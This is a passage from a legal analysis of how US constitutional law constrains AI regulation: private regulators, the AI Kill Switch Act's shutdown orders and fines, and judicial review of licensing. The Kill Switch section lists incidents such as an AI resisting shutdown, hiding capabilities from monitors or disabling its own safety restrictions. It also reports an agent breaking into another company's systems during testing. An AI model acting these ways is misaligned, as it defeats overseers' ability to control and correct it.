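A certificate that a model needs before release is a license, even if a private evaluator issues it. The federal government lets private people make some decisions like this. The Federal Aviation Administration allows employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify parts of a design on its behalf, but it may reconsider their decisions at any time. In *Cospito v. Heckler* (1984), patients at a New Jersey psychiatric hospital lost federal benefits after the hospital lost its private accreditation. A federal appeals court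 rejected their claim of unconstitutional delegation to the accreditor because the Secretary of Health and Human Services kept the final authority.

Those examples suggest that a passing certificate could lawfully take effect immediately if the supervisor could revoke it, though a model whose weights the developer plans to publish would still need a waiting period before release.

A failing certificate is harder to defend because it immediately keeps the developer out of the market. Congress could reduce the problem by passing a statute that forbids release until the supervisor decides, and gives the supervisor perhaps 14 days after the private body's recommendation to do so. The developer would still have to wait, but the delay would come from the statute and the official's pending decision rather than from the private body's certificate.

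### Barring a release

The government should make any decision to bar a release or withdraw a model already in use, or at least review the merits before the decision takes effect. *Alpine* strongly supports this, since a ban on a developer's main product could harm the developer as much as expulsion from FINRA harms a brokerage firm. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the private body would probably also need the supervising agency's permission before demanding records or opening a case.

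Writers who disagree about private regulators mostly agree that serious sanctions should require federal involvement before they take effect. Hoefer, who supports a FINRA for AI, would have a federal supervisor review them first. The Cato Institute, which opposes copying FINRA, would reserve suspensions of a model for a federal agency or require prompt agency review first. Thomas expects limits on budget and capacity to leave suspensions to the supervisor, but the law would not forbid the private body to impose one. Congress would need to make that division of work a rule.

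Prior review does not have to delay an emergency response. If the private staff found that a released model was helping attackers break into hospitals, they could send their evidence to the Secretary, who could issue the order the same day.

### Unappointed officials

The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues that government supervision would not make a FINRA for AI constitutional, because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, writes that FINRA enforces federal law alongside the SEC, yet none of its officials was appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. Morgan writes that "the presidency can't be privatized". Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, makes the same argument about the directors of private bodies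 to which Congress gives government power.

In *Kielczewski v. SEC*, the D.C. Circuit is reviewing an SEC order that upheld penalties FINRA imposed on William Kielczewski. Washington Legal Foundation argues in its 2026 brief that the order is void because neither the President nor any other constitutional officeholder appointed FINRA's hearing officers. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the foundation filed the brief on July 22.

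*Kielczewski* could matter more than *Alpine* for an AI regulator because it concerns a completed case in which the SEC has already reviewed the penalties. SEC review answers much of the private nondelegation objection. It does not fully answer the appointments objection, because in *Lucia* the Supreme Court treated the SEC's own judges as officers even though the commission could review their decisions.

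FINRA argues that it is not part of the government. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) in *Alpine* describes a private corporation continuing a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation in the securities business. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it by statute to serve public goals and the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Even the Fifth Circuit held that the horse-racing Authority is private under that test, so its directors do not need federal appointments.

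A private AI regulator would have a weaker claim to tradition, since no such body has existed. Building it from the Frontier Model Forum, as Thomas proposed in April, would at least give it a private origin. His July suggestion that Congress might name the first independent governors is risky, because a court that considered them federal officers would also hold, under *Buckley*, that Congress could not choose them.

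The Justice Department has not settled the question. It opposed Supreme Court review in *Alpine* because it considered the case an "especially poor vehicle", according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). According to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers*, this is a sign that the administration is waiting for a better case against FINRA.

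Congress could avoid much of the danger by not letting the private body hold hearings. The body's staff would present their evidence to a hearing officer appointed by the Secretary, and the Secretary would make the final decision.

### A board the President cannot remove

Thomas regards the board as the best protection left against political control after *Slaughter*, because the President could not dismiss its members. But if a court held that the board was part of the government, its members would be officers who enforce a law against private companies, and *Slaughter* would almost certainly let the President remove them.

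*Free Enterprise Fund* is an uncomfortable precedent for a private regulator. Congress set up the accounting board in that case as a private nonprofit corporation, but everyone agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from removal. Thomas can point out that the SEC appointed those members, and the Court itself contrasted the board with private self-regulatory organizations for that reason.

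However, the Supreme Court has also looked beyond appointments. In 2015 it held that Amtrak is governmental for separation-of-powers purposes, partly because the political branches define its mission and supervise its budget. Thomas's supervisor would approve the AI body's budget, veto candidates for its board and rewrite its rules. Too little supervision would violate the private nondelegation doctrine, but each added control would strengthen the argument that the body is a government agency with an invalid board. The courts that treat FINRA and the horse-racing Authority as private have so far left room for a body to be supervised enough to satisfy the doctrine and still count as private. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a body of this kind since *Slaughter*.

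The industry governors raise a separate due process problem. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that a state board of independent optometrists could not fairly judge optometrists who worked for a competing chain. An AI body might have only a dozen members, so almost any case would involve a rival of someone on the board. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about horse racing, where the district court had found no proof that the directors had financial interests in regulating their competitors. An AI body should keep industry governors out of individual cases, even if they help write the rules.

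Even if the board survives all these challenges, the President could still fire the supervisor and appoint someone who would approve a friendly company's model or block a critic's. He could not fire the private scientists who tested the model. Their results would remain on the record, and the critic could use them in court to show that the official reason for the refusal was false. A private body can therefore protect the evidence from the President better than a commission can, but it cannot keep the decision out of his control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also favors independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls.

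### Supervision and speed

The Cato Institute makes a practical objection, that a private regulator would lose its main attraction, speed, as it gained power. The Constitution would require more approvals, appeals and hearings, which would slow it down. Cato sees this in FINRA's history. In the 1930s, SEC Chairman William O. Douglas described the government as keeping a shotgun "behind the door" in case self-regulation failed. After a series of failures, Congress expanded the SEC's control in 1975, and the SEC now reviews far more of what private regulators do.

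Cato would divide the work among several private bodies. One might test for cyber risks, supervised by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks, supervised by the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Each supervising agency would understand the subject, and a body that only tested models would need much less supervision than one that could also punish developers. But a general-purpose model could need approval from several bodies, and any one of them could delay it.

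Supporters reply that supervision need not be slow. The SEC oversees thousands of brokerages, while an AI supervisor would deal with about a dozen developers and could review a proposed test or refusal within days. Thomas also argues that Congress has never given an ordinary agency market salaries, industry funding and faster rulemaking together, but has repeatedly given private regulators all three.

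Cato is right about the power to bar a release. Once an official must review every refusal, the private body saves little time over a Commerce Department office that does the same work. The supporters have a better case on testing, where the main obstacle is hiring enough skilled engineers. A private body could still help with hiring if its role were limited to writing tests, running them and reporting the results.

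### Paying for it with industry fees

Congress can make an industry pay for its own regulation. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld fees that the Secretary of Transportation charged pipeline companies to fund safety programs, and declined to apply a stricter delegation rule to taxes. *Consumers' Research* later upheld a charge that a private company helps calculate.

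Thomas's plan would charge companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Foreign developers would therefore contribute when they use American data centers, and no single developer could threaten the body's budget by withholding money. Congress would set the minimum and maximum charge as percentages of spending on computing. A maximum would satisfy even Justice Gorsuch's demand for a cap, although a maximum far above the body's needs would leave as much discretion as the $5 trillion limit in the majority's hypothetical.

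The private body should not set the rate, because many of the companies paying it would have no vote on the board. It could estimate its costs, as the telephone fund's administrator does, and the supervisor could then set the rate.

Industry fees also raise a question under the Appropriations Clause, which forbids spending money from the Treasury without an act of Congress. FINRA's fees never enter the Treasury. If a court decided that an AI body was governmental, the statute authorizing its fees would probably still satisfy the clause. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding from the Federal Reserve because a law identified the source and purpose of the money.

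Fines need different treatment. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court held that a mayor could not fairly try traffic cases when the fines provided much of the village's income. Critics complain that FINRA spends the fines it collects, and Thomas suggests that Congress could avoid this conflict of interest in a new statute. The simplest rule would send all fines to the Treasury.

None of these precedents would help a regulator created by executive order. Without a statute, the President could not impose the charge on computing companies, and the regulator would have to fund itself with whatever its members agreed to pay.

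## The AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders and fines

Even a private AI regulator would have to leave shutdowns and large fines mostly to the government. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to impose both. Under the Constitution, an agency may shut down a dangerous product before its maker gets a hearing, but it often needs a jury trial before it can collect a fine.

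### When DHS could order a shutdown

The Act would cover AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud-computing prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt new models such as Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model that earned nothing in 2025. DHS could argue that the test counts revenue from all of a company's frontier models, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide whether that reading is correct.

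DHS could also change the definitions, because the Act tells it to update them by rule every year. The Secretary could weigh any factor the Secretary considers relevant. That discretion would probably pass the intelligible principle test but not Justice Gorsuch's stricter one.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from answering requests, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that such an incident had occurred. The Act lists four kinds:

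- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

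Only the second kind requires harm. A coding agent that switched off a safety filter to finish a task might meet the definition. The main limit is therefore that the response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

However, nothing that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing counts as a covered incident. The developer in the running example could therefore release its model without risking an order under this Act, even though government testers had found that it helps cyberattackers. The Act could not have supported the June order against Anthropic either, because that order responded to researchers' prompts, not to anything a deployed model had done on its own.

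The exclusion might cover the event that prompted the bill. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Reps. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the bill two days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could answer that the Act defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", which an agent has left once it enters another company's systems. The Act would still not cover the unreleased model, because it applies only to technology that a company offers to others.

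The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Since the Senate confirms both the Secretary of Homeland Security and the agency's director, the Appointments Clause should pose no problem. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and usage data, notify its users and confirm that it had obeyed. The Department of Homeland Security would then check that the company had done so, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

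The Act sets no end date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. It provides no hearing, only the 48-hour window for reconsideration and the 60-day window for a court petition. A company that fixed the fault in the third month would have missed both deadlines and would depend on the Secretary to lift the order. A company challenging an order in court would still be in a better position than Anthropic was in June, because the Act does not exempt DHS from the APA. Judges could set aside an arbitrary or poorly explained order, and the company could ask them to suspend it while they decided.

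In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed before this Congress ends. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control. In September Senator John Kennedy (R-Louisiana) sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, to advance a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked the request.

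### Ordering first and hearing later

Due process requires notice and a chance to respond, usually before the government takes property. A company already selling a model has contracts and customers to lose, so a shutdown order would almost certainly trigger this protection.

Courts decide how much procedure the government owes by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and his written answers, and offered him an oral hearing only afterward. The Supreme Court upheld the process after weighing three factors:

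- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The Court thought the medical reports were reliable enough that an earlier hearing would add little.

In an emergency, the government's interest can justify acting before it holds a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Court held that when inspectors considered food rotten, a city could seize and destroy it without first hearing from the owner. People might have eaten the food during the delay, and the owner could sue later if the inspectors were wrong.

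The federal law in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to the Kill Switch Act. It required inspectors to halt mining at once if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The Court upheld the law because mine operators could get a prompt hearing and judicial review afterward. The Secretary of the Interior had to respond to requests for temporary relief within five days, and an order to stop mining expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing.

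The Kill Switch Act also sets a five-day limit, but the Secretary could meet it by doing nothing, because silence would count as a refusal. With no hearing or expiry date, the company would have much less protection than the mine operators had.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) suggests that this could be a serious defect. New York racing officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that the test result justified suspending him before a hearing, but that the state had to offer a prompt hearing afterward. State law gave officials so much time to rule that he could have served the whole suspension before they decided.

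A court would therefore probably accept the Secretary's power to switch off a model before a hearing. The Act would be most vulnerable on what happens after the shutdown. DHS could reduce the risk by offering a quick hearing under its own rules, since nothing in the Act forbids one. Congress could reduce it further by copying the expiry dates and hearings in the FRONTIER Act.

The model's customers would have a much weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying the home for their care, although they might have to move. The government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. A hospital that relied on a suspended model would be in a similar position.

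### An order based on classified tests

If Congress removed the testing exclusion, the Secretary could shut down a model because of its test results. Those results might well be classified, since the June executive order and the Senate's testing bill both provide for classified testing.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the best guide to what evidence the developer could see. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, had ordered Ralls to stop wind-farm construction before President Obama ordered the company to sell the project. The government argued that Ralls had already had a chance to present its case in its filings and a meeting with officials. The appeals court disagreed because Ralls could not rebut evidence it had never seen. It held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence,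 but not the classified evidence.

An AI developer would need enough unclassified information to check whether the test was valid. Testers may have used an early version of the model, or one without the safeguards that protect the public version. If the developer knows only that its model "failed a cyber evaluation", it cannot tell whether either mistake occurred. Under *Mathews*, the risk of error would be high, and disclosing which version was tested and with which safeguards would place little burden on the government, which could still keep the test questions secret.

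The classified part of the evidence could still count against the developer. The Federal Aviation Administration revoked the licenses of two foreign pilots because of classified intelligence, and in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) the appeals court in Washington accepted the procedure, partly because the judges could read the classified record privately. Judges can also read a classified test report privately, but they would have no expert from the developer to point out technical mistakes.

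The government could let a lawyer or engineer with a security clearance read the report. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the Treasury should have considered that option, or an unclassified summary, before relying on classified evidence against an Oregon charity. The error did not change the result because the other evidence was strong enough. Other courts need not follow the ruling, but a large AI developer that already works with the government on classified projects would have a good case for the same treatment.

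The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to request reconsideration but does not require the Secretary to give reasons with the order. A company that received the summary on the third day would already have had to submit its request without knowing what to dispute.

### Why some fines need a jury

The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors and imposed a $300,000 penalty through its in-house process. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the case was one of the "Suits at common law" in which the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury.

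The Court first considered the remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Common-law courts used juries and awarded money, while courts of equity sat without juries and mostly issued orders such as injunctions. The Court treated a civil fine as a common-law remedy because it punishes a wrongdoer instead of restoring what a victim lost. Securities fraud's resemblance to common-law fraud confirmed that conclusion.

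The SEC relied on an exception for "public rights", which lets Congress have agencies decide some disputes without a jury. The Court has never fully defined the exception, but it covers historic categories such as tax collection, immigration, foreign commerce, public lands, public benefits and patents. The majority held that it did not cover the case against Jarkesy and warned that reading it broadly would leave little of the jury right.

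Agencies can still impose some fines in-house under *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which allowed them for unsafe workplaces. In *Jarkesy*, the Court distinguished that decision instead of overruling it. The safety rules in *Atlas Roofing* were technical standards with no common-law equivalent, whereas the SEC in *Jarkesy* was enforcing a ban on conduct very close to common-law fraud.

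The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for those involving an emergency order. The Secretary would decide liability after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the Act does not mention a jury. DHS would compare a rule requiring a shutdown mechanism to the workplace standards in *Atlas Roofing*. The company would stress the size of the fines and the Court's reluctance to extend the exception. DHS has a respectable argument, but it would be weaker if DHS alleged that a company had lied about an incident, because that allegation is close to fraud.

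### The FCC's way of imposing fines

Two years after *Jarkesy*, the Court approved a different kind of penalty. Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold access to their customers' location data through intermediaries. News reports in 2018 revealed security failures, including a Missouri sheriff's use of the system without proper legal authorization. The FCC assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. Both companies paid, then argued in court that they should have had a jury.

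In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FCC, eight to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts explained that the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury before a court or agency conclusively settles someone's legal rights, not at every earlier stage. An FCC penalty order doesn't settle those rights, because the company can refuse to pay. The Justice Department must then sue and prove the whole case to a jury, as if the FCC had never found any facts.

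The decision depends on the FCC's limited power over a company that has not paid. The FCC cannot seize assets, charge interest or penalize nonpayment, and the statute forbids it to hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could garnish wages or deduct a fine from a tax refund. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have refunded the companies, which had paid believing they had to.

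The Kill Switch Act has none of the FCC statute's safeguards. It does not require a jury trial before collection, and DHS would have to count "previous violations" when setting later fines, so an unpaid fine could increase the next one. The government might also deduct a fine from what it owes the company under federal contracts. The Act lets the Attorney General sue over violations as an alternative to an in-house fine, but it does not require a suit before a fine is collected.

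The Act looks more like a second procedure available to the FCC, in which an agency judge or the commission imposes a fine after a formal hearing and only an appeals court can review the fine. The FCC does not use that procedure, and the Court did not rule on it.

### What an agency could do without a jury

Refusing a license takes no money from the developer and does not resemble a common-law suit, so an agency can do it without a jury, subject to later judicial review. Agencies have also long suspended licenses and ordered companies to stop unlawful conduct. Under the APA, an agency must give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before starting proceedings to withdraw the license, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

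Justice Thomas has questioned whether agencies should be the first to decide even those cases when private property is at stake, but the Court has not adopted that view. The table shows how current law applies to the AI proposals.

| Sanction | Example | Can an agency impose it without a jury? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a license | A law requiring approval before release | Yes |
| Suspending or revoking a license | Private auditors' licenses under the Great American draft | Yes, usually after notice and a chance to correct the problem |
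| Suspending or shutting down a model | The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Yes, and before a hearing in a real emergency |
| Fine for not registering or not joining a testing program | $10,000 a day in the FRONTIER Act, at least $1 million a day in the Senate's testing bill | Possibly, under *Atlas Roofing* |
| Fine for lacking a shutdown mechanism or defying an order | Up to $2 million or $20 million a day in the Kill Switch Act | Possibly, but the size of the fines invites a challenge |
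| Fine for lying to the regulator | False test results in a license application | Probably not, because the claim resembles fraud |
| Fine for carelessly releasing a harmful model | A general duty of care | Probably not, because the claim resembles negligence |
| Fine for breaking an export license | The Export Control Reform Act | Probably, because foreign commerce is a public-rights category |

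Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by copying the FCC's statute. The licensing agency would investigate, hear the company's answer and propose a fine, and the company could pay or demand a trial. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a case about fines for filling wetlands, the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether the defendant is liable but that a judge may set the penalty.

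A licensing system that copied this procedure would need to bar the agency from refusing a license because a developer had not paid a proposed fine. Developers would need the agency's permission each time they released a new model, so such a refusal would mean the fine was no longer optional, and the reasoning in *AT&T* would not protect it. The agency could still consider the conduct behind the fine, as long as the developer could dispute the facts again.

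This approach would also reduce the agency's control, because the Justice Department would decide whether to sue and might decline because of limited resources or different priorities. Congress could let the agency bring its own cases, as the Congressional Research Service notes, or let the company choose between an in-house hearing and a federal court. A company that chose the in-house hearing would voluntarily waive its right to a jury.

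Shutdown orders need quick procedures much more than fines do. Fines can be slow if the agency can stop the dangerous conduct. The government could shut down a model right away and then spend three years proving that the developer owed a fine for what the model did before the shutdown.

### Suing before the agency finishes

A company must normally finish an agency's in-house penalty case before asking an appeals court to review the decision. *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) created an exception, so a developer might go to court before the case ends.

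Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had bought a smaller competitor. In 2020, as the FTC was starting an in-house case to challenge the purchase, Axon sued in a federal trial court. It argued that the FTC's administrative law judges had unconstitutional protection from removal and that the agency should not act as both prosecutor and judge. The FTC answered that Axon could raise those points on appeal if it lost there.

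The Supreme Court let Axon's suit proceed. Justice Kagan considered whether later review would be meaningful, whether the claims were separate from the merits of the case, and whether they fell outside the agency's expertise, and she found that all three factors favored Axon. The FTC knew about mergers but had no special knowledge of constitutional structure, and Axon's objection had nothing to do with whether its purchase harmed competition. Most importantly, Axon complained about having to go through an illegitimate proceeding at all, and an appeals court could not undo that afterward.

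The decision settled only where Axon could sue and left open whether its arguments were right. A developer with an ordinary complaint, such as that its test results are wrong or that the agency demanded too many documents, must still wait for the agency's final decision before suing.

A new AI regulator would be an obvious target for such suits because no court would have ruled on its structure. If DHS brought its first penalty case over a missing shutdown mechanism, the company could go to a trial court and challenge the hearing officer's appointment or protection from removal. It could also argue that only a jury may impose the fine. *Axon* did not involve a jury claim, but the company would likewise be objecting that the wrong tribunal is hearing the case.

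The Kill Switch Act sends challenges to emergency orders to the appeals court in Washington but does not specify where a company may challenge the penalty process. It would therefore not keep constitutional challenges to that process out of the trial courts, and SpaceX could probably sue in Texas, under the Fifth Circuit's law. Congress could prevent this by stating that the Washington court alone hears every challenge to the regulator, including constitutional ones. The statutes at issue in *Axon* did not mention constitutional challenges to an agency's structure.

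Such a suit can delay an agency for years even if the company eventually loses. The Supreme Court ruled in *Axon* more than three years after the FTC opened its case, which was on hold for most of that time, and the FTC dropped the case a few months later. An AI model could become obsolete during a delay that long. The agency's case continues, however, unless a judge agrees to halt it.

The regulator could avoid early challenges to its in-house proceedings by seeking its first fines in federal court, where the company would already have a judge and the option of a jury. For in-house cases, it could use hearing officers whom the Secretary had appointed and could dismiss. That would remove the usual *Axon* claims, but the company's case would be heard by someone who answered to the Secretary accusing it.

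## E-cigarette and nuclear cases as a guide to challenging a decision

A developer that cannot stop a licensing case early has to wait for the agency's final decision and challenge it on ordinary grounds. No court has reviewed a license for an AI model, but courts often review federal permission to sell e-cigarettes or store nuclear waste. In three 2025 cases about these permissions, the Supreme Court addressed how far an agency may change its demands after companies apply, who may sue, and where.

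### The mass refusal of e-cigarettes

Under a 2009 tobacco law, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell any tobacco product that was not on the US market by February 15, 2007. The company must show that selling the product "would be appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs how many smokers the product would help to quit against how many non-smokers, especially teenagers, it would lead to start. The evidence must come from "well-controlled investigations" or other "valid scientific evidence", and the law largely lets the FDA decide what qualifies.

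An AI license could similarly weigh the help a model gives to people defending computer systems against the help it gives to attackers. The burden of proof would matter just as much. Under the tobacco law, a company that submits too little evidence loses, even if nobody has shown that its product is harmful.

The FDA extended the Tobacco Control Act to e-cigarettes in 2016. That made most products already in stores illegal, so the agency delayed enforcement while companies applied for permission to sell them. A court set the application deadline at September 9, 2020, and more than 500 companies applied, covering over 6.5 million products.

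E-cigarette companies had little guidance on which studies they needed. FDA officials had said in 2018 that the agency would not require any specific studies, and its 2019 guidance repeated that companies would not need long-term ones. In July 2021, ten months after the application deadline, an internal memo called the lack of a randomized trial or a long-term study of users a "fatal flaw". The FDA replaced that memo in August with a softer one, which it then withdrew.

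In its first wave of decisions, the FDA refused 320 applicants permission to sell about 1.2 million products. It wanted strong evidence that sweet flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavors did, and found the companies had none. It finished its rule on what an application must contain in October 2021, after those refusals.

### Whether the FDA changed its demands

Two of the refused companies, Triton and Vapetasia, made liquids with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They argued that the FDA had acted contrary to what it had told them, and the full Fifth Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in April 2025 in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments*.

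Justice Alito's opinion relied on the change-in-position doctrine. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers anyone who seriously relied on the old policy. It need not prove that the new policy is better. But the doctrine helps a company only if the agency changed its position, and on most points the Court found that the FDA had not. Its advice had been too noncommittal for the refusals to contradict it. The comparison with tobacco flavors followed naturally from the FDA's warnings about teenagers and sweet flavors, and the companies had tried to make it in their own applications.

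This reasoning gives agencies an incentive to keep their advice vague, because a company can more easily prove that an agency broke a precise promise. The Court did not decide whether unclear advice could itself violate due process.

The companies did better on the FDA's handling of their plans for keeping products away from minors. The FDA had called these plans "critical" to its review, then decided not to read them "for the sake of efficiency". In the Supreme Court, it no longer defended that choice but argued that the mistake was harmless, because it had later read nearly identical plans from other companies and refused their applications too.

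The APA requires courts to make allowance for harmless errors. But since the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Chenery*, courts have upheld an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and have usually sent flawed decisions back to the agency. The Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result anyway. The Supreme Court found that test too strict, because a court also need not send a case back when the error clearly had no effect. But it doubted the FDA's broader theory too, and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit.

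The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that the limits of harmless error remain unclear. The Court also assumed, without deciding, that the change-in-position doctrine covers nonbinding guidance. That open question matters for AI because a new licensing office would probably announce its first tests in guidance.

### When a test becomes a rule

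The Court in *Wages* also declined to decide whether the FDA should have adopted its requirements through public rulemaking. The Fifth Circuit decided that question for the companies in August 2026, in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*. It held that the requirement to compare products with tobacco flavors was a binding rule in practice, because it controlled the outcome for an unlimited number of applicants. The FDA therefore had to publish a proposal and take comments first. The court threw out the refusals and told the agency to reconsider the requirement, adopt it properly or find another lawful approach.

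The government would answer that agencies may develop policy case by case. *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, which the companies' lawyers wrote for Continuum of Risk, explains that the court accepted this for problems that are new, unfamiliar to the agency, or too varied for a general rule. All three descriptions fit frontier AI. But a policy of refusing every model that scores above 30% on a given test would look even more like a rule than the FDA's requirement did.

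*NicQuid* binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit had also rejected a related claim that the FDA needed to follow the tobacco law's own rulemaking procedure. In that case, the court called the comparison "a balancing test, not a ban", according to FDA Law Blog.

### Who may sue

The tobacco law lets "any person adversely affected" by a refusal seek review within 30 days, either in the federal appeals court in Washington or in the one for the region where they live or have their main place of business. R. J. Reynolds Vapor, a North Carolina company, could have sued in Washington or in the Fourth Circuit when the FDA refused its menthol and berry e-cigarettes. It preferred the Fifth Circuit, so it filed a joint petition there with a Texas vape shop and a Mississippi association of gas stations and convenience stores.

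In *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co* (2025), seven justices held that retailers could challenge the FDA's refusal to authorize e-cigarettes because they would lose sales, rejecting the agency's argument that only the applicant could sue. Justice Barrett reasoned that Congress would have written "applicant" if it had meant only the manufacturer, since the same law lets only the "holder" of an approval challenge its withdrawal. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, dissented because the law gives retailers no role in the application process.

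Pierce (2025) calls *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds* a major victory for corporate forum shopping. The FDA also argued that every company in a joint petition must have its own connection to the court, but raised that point too late for the justices to consider.

Nuclear licensing law makes it much harder to challenge a decision. Interim Storage Partners applied in 2018 to store spent fuel from power plants at a site in West Texas. A Texas state agency sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission critical comments. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and operates oil and gas wells in the region, also commented and asked to join the proceeding. The commission refused, finding that Fasken had not raised a genuine dispute on an important issue, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision. When the commission granted a 40-year license in 2021, Texas and Fasken sued in the Fifth Circuit, which threw out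 the license.

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), without deciding whether the commission had the power to grant the license. Congress allows only a "party aggrieved" to challenge a license, and the challenge must be filed within 60 days. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion held that only the applicant and those the commission has admitted to the proceeding are parties, so sending comments is not enough. Fasken had already lost its challenge to the commission's refusal to admit it, and could not reopen that question in a different court.

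Texas and Fasken also made an ultra vires claim, which they said they could bring without being parties. The Court kept such claims narrow, refusing to allow them where the law already offered a fair route to court. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) describes the majority's reasoning as a series of formalist moves. Twelve days after the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd*, the justices vacated another Fifth Circuit judgment in a dispute between Fasken and the commission.

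A licensing law for AI could copy either wording. A software company in Dallas that had planned to build on a model the agency refused to license could sue over the refusal under "any person adversely affected", but under "party aggrieved" it could sue only if the agency had first let it join the licensing proceeding.

### Questions of law, fact and discretion

How closely judges examine a licensing decision depends on which part the challenger disputes. Suppose Congress has told the Secretary of Commerce to refuse to license any model that poses "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm".

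Whether an attack on hospitals abroad counts as "catastrophic harm" is a question of law, so after *Loper Bright* courts would decide it themselves unless Congress had let the Secretary define the term.

The agency's finding that the model completed 35% of a set of simulated attacks is a finding of fact, so the judges would apply a low standard, asking only whether the agency had evidence that a reasonable person could accept.

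If the law leaves the judgment to the Secretary, the Secretary has discretion to decide whether that result makes the risk unreasonable. Judges review that decision under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard. They look for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made, and may not substitute their own policy judgment for the agency's.

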